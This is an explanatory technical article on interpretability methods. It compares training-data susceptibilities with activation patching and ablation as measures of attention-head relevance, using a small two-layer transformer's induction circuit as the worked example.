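# Susceptibility to training data and activation patching as two measures of component relevance

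## The question and the small transformer on which it was posed

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece, or token. Interpretability researchers try to explain how the network's parts produce that output, and much of their work is on identifying which parts matter when a model predicts token y after context x. They usually ask about attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones in a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models.

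One way to measure how much a head matters is to interfere with it while the network processes the text and see how much the prediction suffers. Ablation and activation patching, long the standard tools, work this way. Another is to ask how the head would respond if the training data had held slightly more text of this kind. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned this second idea into a number, the susceptibility, named after magnetic susceptibility in physics, the rate at which a material's magnetization responds to an outside field. When they compared it with the effect of ablation, token by token, the correlation was very small. Both seem reasonable ways to measure how much a head matters, so the disagreement needs explaining.

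### From text to a loss

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The small model in this section has a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, cut down from GPT-2's 50,000, and splits "wavelength" into "wa", "vel" and "ength". The context x is the sequence of tokens so far, and y is a candidate for the next token.

A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers (256 in this model) for each position in the text. At the start, the list encodes little more than the token and its position. For each position, an attention head then assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, mixes information from them in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the list. A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a large weight. Because heads only add to the list, it is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. A second-layer head works on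 what the first-layer heads have added, so heads in the two layers can cooperate.

After the last layer, the network converts the final list into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities, it exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a head's contribution adds 1 to the first logit, the first token's probability rises to 0.84. A head can also lower a token's probability by raising another token's logit. If the head adds 1 to the second logit instead, the first token's probability falls to 0.47, although its own logit is unchanged.

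The per-token loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to token y after context x. In the example it starts at 0.41, drops to 0.17 when the head favours the first token, and rises to 0.76 when the head favours the second. A model that spread its probability evenly over 5,000 tokens would have a loss of about 8.5 on every token. The population loss is the average per-token loss over the whole distribution of training data, and researchers can only estimate it from samples. Much of what follows depends on the fact that a change in the network can leave this average almost the same while the model gets better at computer code and worse at court opinions.

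Training fixes a network's weights, which then stay the same for every text. Activations are the values the network computes from a particular text, such as what a given head adds to the residual stream at the ninth token. Patching and ablation change activations, whereas susceptibility concerns weights. Baker and colleagues therefore define a component as any chosen subset of the weights, usually those of a single head. The component's weights vary while the remaining weights stay at their trained values.

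### Varying the weights: the localized posterior

Training ends at one particular setting of the weights, but many neighbouring settings would do almost as well, and it is informative to know which ones. The localized posterior is a probability distribution over weight settings that captures this. It gives high probability to settings with low loss and to settings close to the trained ones. "Posterior" is the word in Bayesian statistics for a distribution over unknowns after one has seen the data. In symbols, the probability of a setting w is proportional to

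exp( −nβ · L(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w\*‖² ),

where L(w) is the loss estimated on data, w\* is the trained setting, and ‖w − w\*‖ is the distance between the two. The product nβ controls how harshly the distribution punishes extra loss, and γ controls how tightly it holds on to the trained weights.

Baker and colleagues set nβ to 30 and γ to 300. At those values, a setting whose loss exceeds the trained loss by 0.1 is e⁻³, or about 0.05, times as probable as it would otherwise be. For an increase of 0.01, the factor is 0.74. Moving a single weight by 0.1 without changing the loss multiplies the probability by 0.22. The distribution is a cloud around the trained network, wide in directions where the loss barely changes and narrow where it rises steeply. The pull towards w\* is included because sampling the full posterior of a neural network is computationally infeasible, and because the aim is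 to study the one network that training produced.

Nobody can write down this cloud for millions of weights, so researchers sample from it using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). SGLD starts at the trained weights and takes many small steps. Each step estimates from a small random batch of text which direction lowers the loss, moves the weights slightly that way, pulls them slightly back towards w\*, and adds random noise. The process would be close to ordinary training without the noise, which makes the weights wander through the cloud and visit probable regions more often than improbable ones. To study one component, researchers update only that component's weights.

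For their per-token measurements, Baker and colleagues ran four such chains per component and took 100 draws from each, which gave 400 slightly altered copies of the network. They could measure the loss of each copy on any token. Successive draws in a chain are similar, so the 400 copies carry less information than 400 independent ones would. Baker and colleagues name the quality of this sampling as the main limitation of their method.

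### The model

The test case is a transformer that Hoogland, Wang and colleagues trained to study how structure forms during learning (*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, 2024). It has two layers with eight attention heads each, and about 3 million weights. It has no MLPs, the fully connected layers that ordinary transformers place between attention layers. The researchers chose this design because earlier work had found interesting and fairly legible structures in similar networks. If the eight heads in a layer divide the model's 256 dimensions equally, as is usual, each head has some 33,000 weights, around one per cent of the total.

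The training text was a subset of the Pile, a large public collection that includes web pages, computer code, patents, court opinions and scientific articles. Training ran for about 50,000 steps on batches of 100 texts, each up to 1,024 tokens long. The model first learned which token tends to follow which (up to about step 900), then common short phrases (up to step 6,500). After that, it learned to pick up a pattern from its input text, the ability that makes it useful here.

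That ability concerns induction patterns, in which a token u is followed by a token v, and the same pair appears again later, either immediately or after other text. An example is "The application lists Prior Art from 1998, but the examiner found older Prior Art." In English text, the word after "Prior" is usually "to", but a model that can use the earlier "Prior Art" will expect "Art" after the second "Prior".

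Baker and colleagues add two conditions so that general knowledge of the language can't explain the pattern. The token v must follow u at most 5 per cent of the time in the data overall, and neither token may be very common, like "the", "and" or a comma. The second condition rules out the stock example "the cat ... the cat", which *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) uses for the same pattern.

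The network predicts such repeats with an induction circuit, which consists of attention heads in both layers. At the first "Art", a previous-token head in the first layer attends to the token just before and adds information about "Prior" to the residual stream there. At the second "Prior", an induction head in the second layer uses this information to attend to the first "Art" and raises the logit of "Art". The circuit needs both heads. In this model it formed between roughly steps 6,500 and 17,000, with the previous-token heads forming first.

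### What the sixteen heads do

Papers on this model write a head as layer and number, both counted from zero, so 1:6 is the seventh head of the second layer. Hoogland and colleagues identified the two previous-token heads and the two induction heads by scoring how strongly each head attended to the positions that its supposed role requires. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller inventory of the heads, based mostly on ablation.

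| Heads | Role | Behaviour at the end of training | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:1, 0:4 | previous-token | attend to the token just before the current one | attention, with ablation in agreement |
| 0:5 | current-token | attends almost entirely to the current token | attention |
| 1:6, 1:7 | induction | complete repeated pairs; 1:6 leans towards code and punctuation | attention, with ablation in agreement |
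| 1:0 to 1:5 | multigram | help to predict common phrases; 1:3 and 1:5 specialize in closing what an earlier token opened | ablation |
| 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6, 0:7 | multigram | the same in the first layer; 0:7 supports bracket matching | ablation |

A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, which need not be adjacent. For example, head 1:0 helps with "years ago", and head 1:4 with "prevent ... from". Head 1:5 is the most specialized of the group. Nearly all the tokens that depend on it close a bracket, a quotation mark or something similar.

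To label the heads, Wang and colleagues replaced one head's output with its average over the data and searched 100,000 training samples for the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. A program then tested each token against a fixed sequence of patterns, in the order induction, brackets and the like, phrases with gaps, and plain phrases. The head received the label that explained the largest share of its tokens, even when that share was modest. Bracket-like patterns accounted for 98 per cent of the affected tokens for 1:5, but 43 per cent for 1:3 and 23 per cent for 0:7, and the researchers filled in the rest by reading examples. The labels are therefore useful summaries, but some are much firmer than others. Head 0:5 is the least settled, since Wang and colleagues write that they do not yet fully understand its role, while Baker and colleagues count it as part of the induction circuit.

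The multigram labels come from ablation, so they aren't neutral evidence when ablation and susceptibility disagree about a multigram head. The labels of the previous-token and induction heads are more neutral because they rest on attention scores, which involve neither replacing an activation nor varying the weights. One research group, Timaeus, helped train the model, label its heads and introduce susceptibilities, so most of what is known about this network comes from closely connected work.

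The roles seem to vary less between training runs than the positions of the heads that fill them. Wang and colleagues trained three more copies from different random starting points, and each had a current-token head, at least one previous-token head and at least one induction head, though often in different positions. In one copy, the only induction head was 1:0. Two of the four networks had one induction head, and the others had two.

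### Two questions about one head

Take head 1:6 and the second "Art" in the patent sentence. There are two "what if" questions to ask about them.

If the training distribution gave slightly more weight to "Art" after this exact context, the loss would change, and so would the localized posterior, which depends on the loss. The susceptibility is the rate at which the expected excess population loss changes with this shift in the data when only the weights of 1:6 vary. It can be estimated from samples around the existing network, without training a second one.

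Activation patching measures the effect of changing an activation while the data and all the weights stay fixed. The sentence runs through the network, and at the second "Prior" the experimenter replaces what 1:6 would have added to the residual stream with a different vector. The result is the change in the loss on "Art" for that sentence and that replacement.

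## Relevance as response to a change in the training data

A network's heads depend on the text it was trained on. The small transformer developed induction heads because its training text often repeats pairs of tokens, and predicting the repeats lowers the loss. With more or fewer repeats, those heads would have developed a little differently. Measuring this dependence with susceptibilities can show what each head does.

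Baker and colleagues' main theoretical result is that one sample of weight settings around the existing network is enough to compute the response to every small change in the data.

### Tilting the data

Write q for the training distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of a context x and a next token y. Write q′ for some other distribution, such as one that contains only computer code. The mixture of the two is

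q_h = (1 − h)·q + h·q′.

At h = 0 this is the original data, and at h = 0.1 code replaces a tenth of it. The population loss is an average, so the loss on the mixture is a mixture of the two losses:

L_h(w) = L(w) + h·ΔL(w), where ΔL(w) = L′(w) − L(w)

and L′ is the loss on code alone. If a network has a loss of 2.0 on its training data and 1.5 on code, ΔL is −0.5, and replacing a tenth of the data with code lowers the loss to 1.95. Other weight settings have other values of ΔL. A setting that is better at code and worse at everything else has a lower one.

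The quantity that responds to the tilt is the component loss. Split the weights into v, those of the head under study, and u, all the others, and mark trained values with an asterisk. Then

φ_C(w) = δ(u − u\*) · [L(w) − L(w\*)].

The bracket is the excess population loss, or how much worse the setting w is than the trained network. The factor δ(u − u\*), a Dirac delta, restricts any average of φ_C to settings in which all the other weights keep their trained values. The loss in the bracket is always the loss on the original data, even when a tilt changes which settings are probable. The susceptibility is then

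χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ_C⟩_h / dh, at h = 0,

where the angle brackets stand for the average over the localized posterior, computed with L_h in place of L.

### Why the response needs no retraining

Since L_h = L + h·ΔL, a tilt multiplies the probability of each weight setting by exp(−nβ·h·ΔL(w)), apart from a common factor that makes the probabilities sum to one. At nβ = 30 and h = 0.01, a setting becomes about 3 per cent less probable relative to one whose ΔL is 0.1 lower.

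To find the effect on the average component loss, write that average as a ratio of two integrals:

⟨φ_C⟩_h = N(h) / Z(h), with N(h) = ∫ φ_C(w) · exp(−nβ·L_h(w)) · π(w) dw.

Z(h) is the same integral without φ_C, and π(w) is the factor that holds the weights near w\*. Differentiating either integral with respect to h puts an extra factor of −nβ·ΔL(w) under the integral sign. At h = 0, therefore,

N′/Z = −nβ·⟨φ_C·ΔL⟩ and Z′/Z = −nβ·⟨ΔL⟩.

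By the quotient rule, the derivative of the ratio is N′/Z − (N/Z)·(Z′/Z), which comes to

−nβ · ( ⟨φ_C·ΔL⟩ − ⟨φ_C⟩·⟨ΔL⟩ ).

The expression in parentheses is the covariance of φ_C and ΔL. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Dividing by nβ leaves

χ = −Cov(φ_C, ΔL).

Every average on the right is over the original posterior, so a researcher can draw the weight settings once, evaluate their losses on different kinds of text, and compute the covariance for as many tilts as they like. The result is exact for very small tilts. It describes how the posterior responds, and a network trained afresh on the tilted data might not change in the same way.

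Physicists call this identity the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. In their primer *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, Elliott and Murfet (2026) illustrate it with a simulated magnet, a 20-by-20 grid of spins that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. They put a wall down the middle with a gap one spin wide, chose one spin on the left, and computed its covariance with the total spin of each half. At intermediate temperatures, the spin's covariance with its own half reached at least 25 times its covariance with the other half. So the random fluctuations of the undisturbed system were enough to reveal the wall. In a network, tokens correspond to the chosen spin and heads to the two halves.

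In the simulation, the ratio fell back towards 1 near the temperature at which the whole magnet aligns, so the wall showed up clearly only within a range of temperatures. The corresponding setting in a network is nβ, which the researcher has to choose, and a poor choice could hide a relevant component.

### A score for every token

The loss on q′ is a weighted average of per-token losses, so ΔL is a weighted average too, with the probabilities q′(x, y) as weights and ℓ_xy(w) − L(w) as the terms. Here ℓ_xy is the loss on token y after context x. The covariance with an average is the average of the covariances, so the susceptibility splits in the same way:

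χ = Σ q′(x, y) · χ_xy, with χ_xy = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L).

Each χ_xy is a per-token susceptibility. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a tilt moves a small share ε of the probability onto one token in one context, the resulting susceptibility is ε·χ_xy. The proof uses the fact that the per-token scores average to zero over the training distribution, because the average of ℓ_xy is L by definition. The response to any other data set can then be found by averaging the per-token scores over that data set.

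Baker and colleagues checked this in the small transformer by computing susceptibilities for whole data sets directly and comparing them with averages of per-token scores. Because their direct measurement used a mixture with 10 per cent new data, the averages should have been 10 times as large. The slope of the best-fitting line was 9.79, and the correlation was 0.958. This is good evidence that the two calculations agree, but weaker evidence that either is accurate, since both rely on the same sampling method.

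The split also makes it possible to trace a head's response to particular tokens. On computer code, head 0:1 had a much more negative susceptibility than the other heads. Baker and colleagues added up its negative scores over 163,000 tokens of code and got about −205,000, compared with −145,000 for head 0:0. Spaces contributed most for both heads. They occurred about 43,000 times, with an average score of −1.89 for 0:1 and −1.49 for 0:0. This difference accounts for roughly 17,000 of the 60,000 gap between the two totals. So a good part of head 0:1's apparent special sensitivity to code was a stronger response to spaces, which are common in code.

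The same token can have very different scores in different contexts. For head 0:0, the token "to" had positive scores as an ordinary English word and negative ones as part of a LaTeX command.

### What the sign means

The table below uses invented numbers to show how the sign arises. It lists four draws from the posterior in which only one head's weights vary. The trained network's population loss is 2.00. The last column is minus the covariance between the excess loss and the token's loss relative to the population loss.

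| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population loss | 2.01 | 2.02 | 2.03 | 2.04 | |
| Loss on token A | 3.00 | 3.10 | 3.20 | 3.30 | −0.0011 |
| Loss on token B | 3.30 | 3.20 | 3.10 | 3.00 | +0.0014 |
| Loss on token C | 3.15 | 3.15 | 3.15 | 3.15 | +0.0001 |

Changes to the head that damage the network as a whole make token A less probable. This is expected if the head helps to predict A, so Baker and colleagues read a negative susceptibility as expression. The same changes make token B more probable, as though the trained head had been lowering its probability, perhaps by favouring a different continuation, so they read a positive susceptibility as suppression. The definition in terms of tilts gives the same signs. Adding more of token A to the data favours settings that are also good for the rest of the data, so the expected component loss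 falls, whereas adding more of token B favours settings that are bad for the rest, so the loss rises.

Token C shows a limit of these labels. The head has no effect on C, yet C's score is positive, because the population loss rises while the loss on C stays the same. A score of zero therefore means that the token depends on the head as much as the average token does, and a token that benefits from the head less than average also has a positive score. Baker and colleagues describe positive scores as cases in which the token's own loss goes down, but a positive score alone doesn't establish that. In a preliminary investigation, they found no simple relation between their notion and the older one of suppression neurons, which researchers identify from a neuron's direct effect on the logits.

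In the formula that splits up the per-token score, Baker and colleagues use ψ for the covariance without its minus sign, and Elliott and Murfet do the same. But the verbal interpretation and the accompanying table of signs fit only the version with the minus sign.

### Why the columns are standardized

Researchers collect the per-token scores in a matrix with one row for each token and one column for each head. Before analysing it, they subtract each column's mean and divide by its standard deviation. A score of −3 then means the token's raw score is three standard deviations below that head's average.

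Dividing by the standard deviation removes a factor that nobody computes. The Dirac delta confines φ_C to the slice of weight space where all the other weights have their trained values, so the average of φ_C over the full posterior depends on how much probability that slice has, which varies from head to head. Elliott and Murfet show that this factor multiplies every score in a column by the same number, so the division cancels it exactly. The division also keeps the heads that respond most strongly overall from dominating comparisons. Subtracting the mean removes the part of the covariance that depends on the head but not on the token.

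Standardizing gives every column the same spread, so a head that barely responds to anything looks as responsive as one that responds strongly. Standardized scores can show which tokens a head responds to most, but they can't rank the heads by importance. The zero point also depends on the tokens in the matrix. Baker and colleagues took 20,000 tokens from each data set, so mathematics problems counted for as much as web pages, whatever their shares in the training data.

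### The estimator

Estimating the susceptibility requires two kinds of SGLD chain, one in which only a single head's weights move and one in which all the weights move. The Dirac delta restricts φ_C to the slice, so the first kind is enough for the terms containing φ_C. But the covariance formula also contains the average of ΔL alone, which has no delta and so ranges over the whole posterior.

With the update rule given by Elliott and Murfet and the original settings, the pull towards the trained weights removes 15 per cent of the displacement at each SGLD step, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.03 per weight.

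| Measurement | γ | nβ | Step size | Batch size | Chains | Draws per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues, whole data sets | 300 | 30 | 0.001 | 64 | 4 | 200 |
| Baker and colleagues, single tokens | 300 | 30 | 0.001 | 16 | 4 | 100 |
| Gordon and colleagues, 14 to 160 million weights | 300 | 3 | 0.00001 | 16 | 4 | 100 |
| Gordon and colleagues, 410 million and 1.4 billion weights | 300 | 10 | 0.00001 | 16 | 4 | 100 |

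The models in the last two rows belong to Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the Pile. For these, Gordon and colleagues used a variant of SGLD that adapts the step size to each weight, and they ran the chain for 55 to 200 steps between draws. The factor for an extra loss of 0.1 rises from 0.05 at nβ = 30 to 0.74 at nβ = 3. The later posterior therefore includes considerably worse networks, and scores from the two papers are not directly comparable.

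Combining the two kinds of draws has a consequence that is easy to overlook. Let a be the excess population loss in a draw where only the head's weights move, and A_C its average over those draws. Let g_xy be the token's relative loss, ℓ_xy − L. Write G_C for its average over the head-only draws and G_all for its average over the draws with all weights free. The estimator is

χ̂_xy = −mean(a·g_xy) + A_C·G_all.

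Elliott and Murfet call the last term a global baseline and explain that it comes from the normalizing constant of the full posterior. The rearrangement that follows is an observation added here and does not come from either paper. Adding and subtracting A_C·G_C gives

χ̂_xy = −[ mean(a·g_xy) − A_C·G_C ] + A_C·(G_all − G_C).

The square bracket is the ordinary covariance over the head-only draws, which is what one would expect from the description "only the head's weights vary". The rest is there because the estimator combines two sets of draws. To see its structure, let g\* be the token's relative loss in the trained network and split the difference once more:

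A_C·(G_all − G_C) = A_C·(G_all − g\*) − A_C·(G_C − g\*).

In the first product on the right, A_C depends only on the head and G_all − g\* depends only on the token. The second product involves both the head and the token. It should usually be smaller, because varying about one per cent of the weights should disturb a token's loss less than varying all of them.

The extra term belongs in the definition. A tilt changes both which settings are probable within the slice and how probable the slice is compared with the rest of weight space. But the second effect mostly reflects how fragile a token's prediction is when the whole network varies, and has little to do with what any particular head does. A_C is positive for any head whose trained weights are close to a minimum of the loss, so the shared product pushes all such heads in the same direction on a given token.

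The extra term can also reverse the sign of a score. In the invented example, A_C is 0.025. Suppose token A's relative loss averages 0.10 more with all weights free than with only the head's weights free. The extra term is then 0.0025, which changes the score for A from −0.0011 to +0.0014.

Subtracting each column's mean doesn't remove the shared product, since the token-specific numbers already average to zero over the training data. Gordon and colleagues add a step that probably removes most of it. After standardizing the columns, they subtract each token's average across all heads to take out a pattern common to every head that would otherwise hide the differences between heads. If the shared product has the same size relative to the spread in each column, this step removes it entirely. Baker and colleagues' main analysis has no such step, and they find that the heads agree closely on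 most tokens. Some of that agreement could come from the estimator, and the researchers could measure how much using only the draws they already have.

### The link to learning coefficients

Baker and colleagues chose the component loss because of its connection to singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many weight settings give the same predictions. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, which measures how many weight directions the data pin down near a solution. The usual estimate is nβ times the average excess loss:

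λ̂ = nβ · ( ⟨L⟩ − L(w\*) ).

If the data determine all d weights of a model, the coefficient λ is d/2. Neural networks usually have much smaller coefficients because their loss hardly changes in many directions. Watanabe proved that the coefficient determines how well a Bayesian model generalizes, with an expected error of approximately λ/n after n training examples.

If only one head's weights vary, the same formula gives that head's coefficient, λ_C, which is nβ times the average component loss within the slice. A susceptibility is a derivative of the average component loss with an additional division by nβ, so

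χ ≈ (1/(nβ)²) · dλ_C/dh.

At nβ = 30, the factor (nβ)² is 900, so a susceptibility of 0.001 corresponds to a change of about 0.009 in the learning coefficient when the tilt is one per cent. On this reading, the susceptibility measures how quickly the head's effective complexity changes with the data. This interpretation gives the theory a foundation that ablation scores lack, since learning coefficients have a proven relation to generalization.

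The relation is only approximate, partly because the coefficient for tilted data uses the tilted loss inside the bracket, while φ_C keeps the original one. For example, if the loss is a quadratic bowl, the coefficient is d/2 whatever the data, so its rate of change is zero. But the susceptibility to a single token is generally not zero, and depends on how sharply the token's loss curves compared with the population loss.

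Elliott and Murfet derive this curvature term but set it aside because it averages to zero over the data. The term can still differ from one token to the next, so differences in curvature could produce structured scores even without the cubic part of the loss, which makes the bowl lopsided. Elliott and Murfet therefore go too far when they attribute the structure in the measured scores to the cubic part and treat the results on the small transformer as direct evidence for it.

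### What it costs

The expense comes from sampling, because every head needs its own chains. Baker and colleagues estimate that the cost for one checkpoint, a saved copy of the network, grows as

m · C · (T + k·F),

where m is the number of heads, C the number of SGLD samples (on the order of 100), T the time for one training step, k the number of data sets and F the time to run the network once on a batch. They computed susceptibilities for all 384 attention heads of the Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion weights, at about $2,000 and $5,000 respectively for a single checkpoint of each.

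Per-token scores take a lot of computation even for small networks. Scoring the 3-million-weight transformer and three copies trained from other random starting points took 50 hours on 16 A100 graphics processors, or about 200 processor-hours per network. Gordon and colleagues used 16 newer processors for Pythia's 14-million-weight model and 40 for the 1.4-billion-weight model, with runs of up to five days, but didn't log the exact hours.

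Ablation also requires a separate run for every head, so the compute needed for the two methods grows similarly with the number of heads. But ablating a head takes one pass through the network for each text, whereas a per-token susceptibility takes 400, one for each draw, plus the sampling. Baker and colleagues see no theoretical or practical obstacle to applying susceptibilities to models with 10 billion weights, and they mention preliminary work suggesting that a subset of the heads might be enough.

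### What its proponents claim for it

The main attraction of susceptibilities is that a researcher has to specify little in advance. Activation patching usually starts from a task with a known right answer and a second prompt that differs from the first in the relevant respect. Susceptibilities need neither, so researchers can look for structure that nobody thought to test for. They take ordinary text and get a score for every token and every head, using one set of draws for all the tokens. Baker and colleagues call the per-token contributions attribution scores in their summary for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

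Gordon and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect such structure. They break the distribution of next tokens into modes, each of which pairs a pattern in contexts with a pattern in continuations. In a simplified language where a full stop precedes either a capitalized word or a new line, one mode describes the average of the two continuations and another describes the contrast between them. A token's list of scores across the heads is a weighted sum of the network's responses to the modes, and the weights depend only on the data. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar weights, and therefore similar scores.

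To test this, the researchers computed scores for 780,000 tokens in the Pythia model with 14 million weights and grouped tokens with similar scores. An automatic procedure, given no list of patterns to look for, found 510 groups. One group contained asterisks used for multiplication, and another contained asterisks that marked italics. A third contained "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. A language model labelled the groups, and the researchers reviewed the labels. They judged that in most of a random sample of 30 groups, a single theme described more than 90 per cent of the tokens.

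As an outside check, Gordon and colleagues compared the groups with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that looks for recurring patterns in a network's activations. About half of the groups (259 of 510) had a matching feature. The comparison is loose because the autoencoder came from a larger Pythia model, and they caution against reading too much into the rate. Still, scores without real information about the network probably could not sort tokens by function this well. Repeating the grouping on larger models produced fewer groups, between 241 and 358. The researchers suggest that sampling is harder in models with more weights, and that larger networks respond to more patterns at once, which could make the groups less distinct.

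Although the method needs no task, a researcher still has to choose which weights form a component, how strongly to penalize extra loss, and which tokens to include when standardizing. The per-token scores are relative to the average token, so they measure how a head's response varies over the data, but not how much worse the network would perform without the head.

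## Relevance as the effect of replacing activations

Patching and ablation take an interventionist view of relevance. They change a head's output and let the later parts of the network run as usual on the altered residual stream. The more the prediction changes, the more it depends on the head.

The main strength of activation patching is that a researcher can run a network on the same sentence with and without a change to one head, so any difference in the output must come from that change. Medicine has to compare groups because a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment. Observing activations without changing them gives weaker evidence. Researchers often train a small classifier, or probe, to read some property off a network's activations, but a probe can succeed even if no later component uses the property. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual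 Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) gives this as the reason to prefer patching.

Unlike a susceptibility, the measure also has a natural zero. If a head has no effect on a token, replacing its output leaves the loss on that token unchanged.

### One experiment, step by step

Two papers shaped much of current practice. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared the variants then in use, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) is a practical guide. The basic procedure has hardly changed since. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts activation patching tools for non-experts, still describes two prompts and three runs of the network.

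Take head 1:6 of the small transformer and the patent sentence from earlier, cut off just before the second "Art".

1. The clean prompt is "The application lists Prior Art from 1998, but the examiner found older Prior". The researcher runs the network on it and saves, or caches, the activations, including what 1:6 adds to the residual stream at the last token.
2. The corrupted prompt differs in one word: "The application lists Prior Use from 1998, but the examiner found older Prior". It should have the same number of tokens, so that positions line up. The pattern now points to "Use", and the researcher records the output.
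3. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt again, but overwrites the output of 1:6 at the last token with the cached one.
4. A metric compares the three runs.
5. The researcher repeats the third run for every other head, or every head and position, and sees which replacements matter.

The logits in the table are invented. They are based on the assumptions that 1:6 adds 3 to the logit of the token it copies, that the other induction head, 1:7, adds 1, and that all tokens other than these three have negligible probability. The last row shows the reverse replacement.

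| Run | "Art" | "Use" | "to" | "Art" minus "Use" | Loss on "Art" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.14 |
| Corrupted | 2 | 6 | 4 | −4 | 4.14 |
| Corrupted, with 1:6 from the clean run | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.41 |
| Clean, with 1:6 from the corrupted run | 3 | 5 | 4 | −2 | 2.41 |

A common metric is the logit difference between the two competing answers. If this difference is −4 in the corrupted run, 4 in the clean run and 2 in the patched run, the patch recovers 6 of the 8 points, or 0.75. Zhang and Nanda normalize their results this way, so 0 usually means no effect and 1 means full recovery. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, uses the same ratio and warns that it can fall outside that range, because a patch can overshoot the clean value or push the output the wrong way.

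Path patching, in which the replaced activation reaches only one chosen later component, can show how two heads cooperate. For example, it would show whether a previous-token head affects the prediction through head 1:6 or by some other route.

### Restoring a prediction and breaking it

Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the original prediction. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the original activations are necessary to maintain the prediction. In the invented example, both give 0.75 by logit difference because the two induction heads add their contributions independently.

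The results differ when components depend on each other. If the corrupted prompt replaces the whole pair, so that the application lists "Public Use", the text has no earlier "Prior" and the induction heads add nothing. The logits are then 2 for "Art", 2 for "Use" and 4 for "to", and the loss on "Art" is 2.24.

We now patch the two previous-token heads together, at the position just after "Prior" or "Public". Noising them in the clean run labels "Art" as the token that followed "Public". The induction heads then find no match, and the loss on "Art" rises from 0.14 to 2.24, so the previous-token heads are necessary. Denoising them in the corrupted run labels "Use" as the token that followed "Prior". The induction heads then copy "Use", and the loss on "Art" rises from 2.24 to 4.14. Restoring the clean output of these necessary heads makes the prediction worse because the circuit needs both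 the label and the word "Art" itself.

By contrast, denoising head 1:6 at the last token raises the logit of "Art" to 5 and makes it the top prediction, even though every earlier head still has its corrupted output. This works because the cached output of 1:6 already reflects the clean text and the first layer's processing of it. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore say that successful denoising identifies a cross-section of a circuit, whereas noising can show every part the behaviour depends on.

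They describe the dependence in this example as an AND gate, in which the output needs all the inputs. In an OR gate, any one input is enough, so denoising either input restores the output, while noising either one has no effect because the other still works. Backup heads, which take over when another head fails, are the usual example. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that noising recovers complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, and that denoising does the reverse. Both methods recover gates whose inputs add up. Most automated methods for finding circuits rely on noising, so Chen and colleagues expect them to miss parts of OR gates and propose running both tests.

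Necessity and sufficiency therefore need separate evidence. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) makes this precise for an idealized one-block network by comparing activation patching with weight ablation. The two effects depend on different quantities, and without further assumptions neither bounds the other.

### Ablation and the ablation delta

Patching needs a second prompt, and much ordinary text has no obvious counterpart to serve as one. Ablation instead replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value. Three choices of this value are common.

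Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros. In the invented example, this lowers the logit of "Art" in the clean run from 6 to 3 and raises the loss from 0.14 to 1.41. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a data set. If the average output of 1:6 raised the logit of "to" by half a point and affected nothing else, the loss would be 1.77. Resample ablation uses the activation from a different input. With the corrupted prompt as that input, the loss is 2.41. Heimersheim and Nanda treat resample ablation as another name for noising, but the other input can also be a random piece of text, in which case researchers average over many draws.

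The per-token ablation delta is the loss after ablation minus the loss before it:

Δ_xy = ℓ_xy(ablated) − ℓ_xy(original).

The three ablations of 1:6 give deltas of 1.26, 1.62 and 2.26 because each changes the head's output differently. Zero ablation removes everything the head contributes, including any constant part that later layers may rely on. Mean ablation keeps the constant part and removes what varies with the text. Resampling from the corrupted prompt replaces correct information with misleading information, so its delta combines the effects of losing the contribution to "Art" and adding one to "Use".

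Heimersheim and Nanda prefer mean ablation to zero ablation, since an activation of zero has no special meaning. They prefer noising and denoising to both, partly because activations from another prompt tend to keep the network closer to states it normally reaches, and partly because they give more control over what changes. In "The Colosseum is in", the activations encode the language, the landmark and the fact that the text states a location, and an ablation can disturb all of these at once. Activations from "The Louvre is in" change only the landmark, and activations from an Italian translation change only the language. Zero ablation is still used when no suitable pair of prompts exists. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text, offers it for that case, with a warning that it takes the network outside its normal range by construction.

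Ablation can also test whether a whole circuit is sufficient for a behaviour. *Retrieval and competition*, a 2026 study of a protein model, zeroed every component outside a proposed circuit and checked whether the behaviour remained.

The ablation delta is more convenient to compare with susceptibilities because it needs no corrupted prompt and is defined for every token of ordinary text. Baker and colleagues use it for this comparison. The signs are opposite, since a head that helps predict a token has a positive ablation delta and, in their interpretation, a negative susceptibility.

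If researchers ablate a second-layer head of the small transformer throughout a text, each token's delta reflects only the removal of the head's output at the position where the model predicts that token, because no later attention layer moves the change to other positions. For a first-layer head, the delta also includes the effect of ablating the head at earlier positions, because the second layer reads from them. Ablating a previous-token head therefore damages an induction prediction many tokens later.

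### The gradient shortcut

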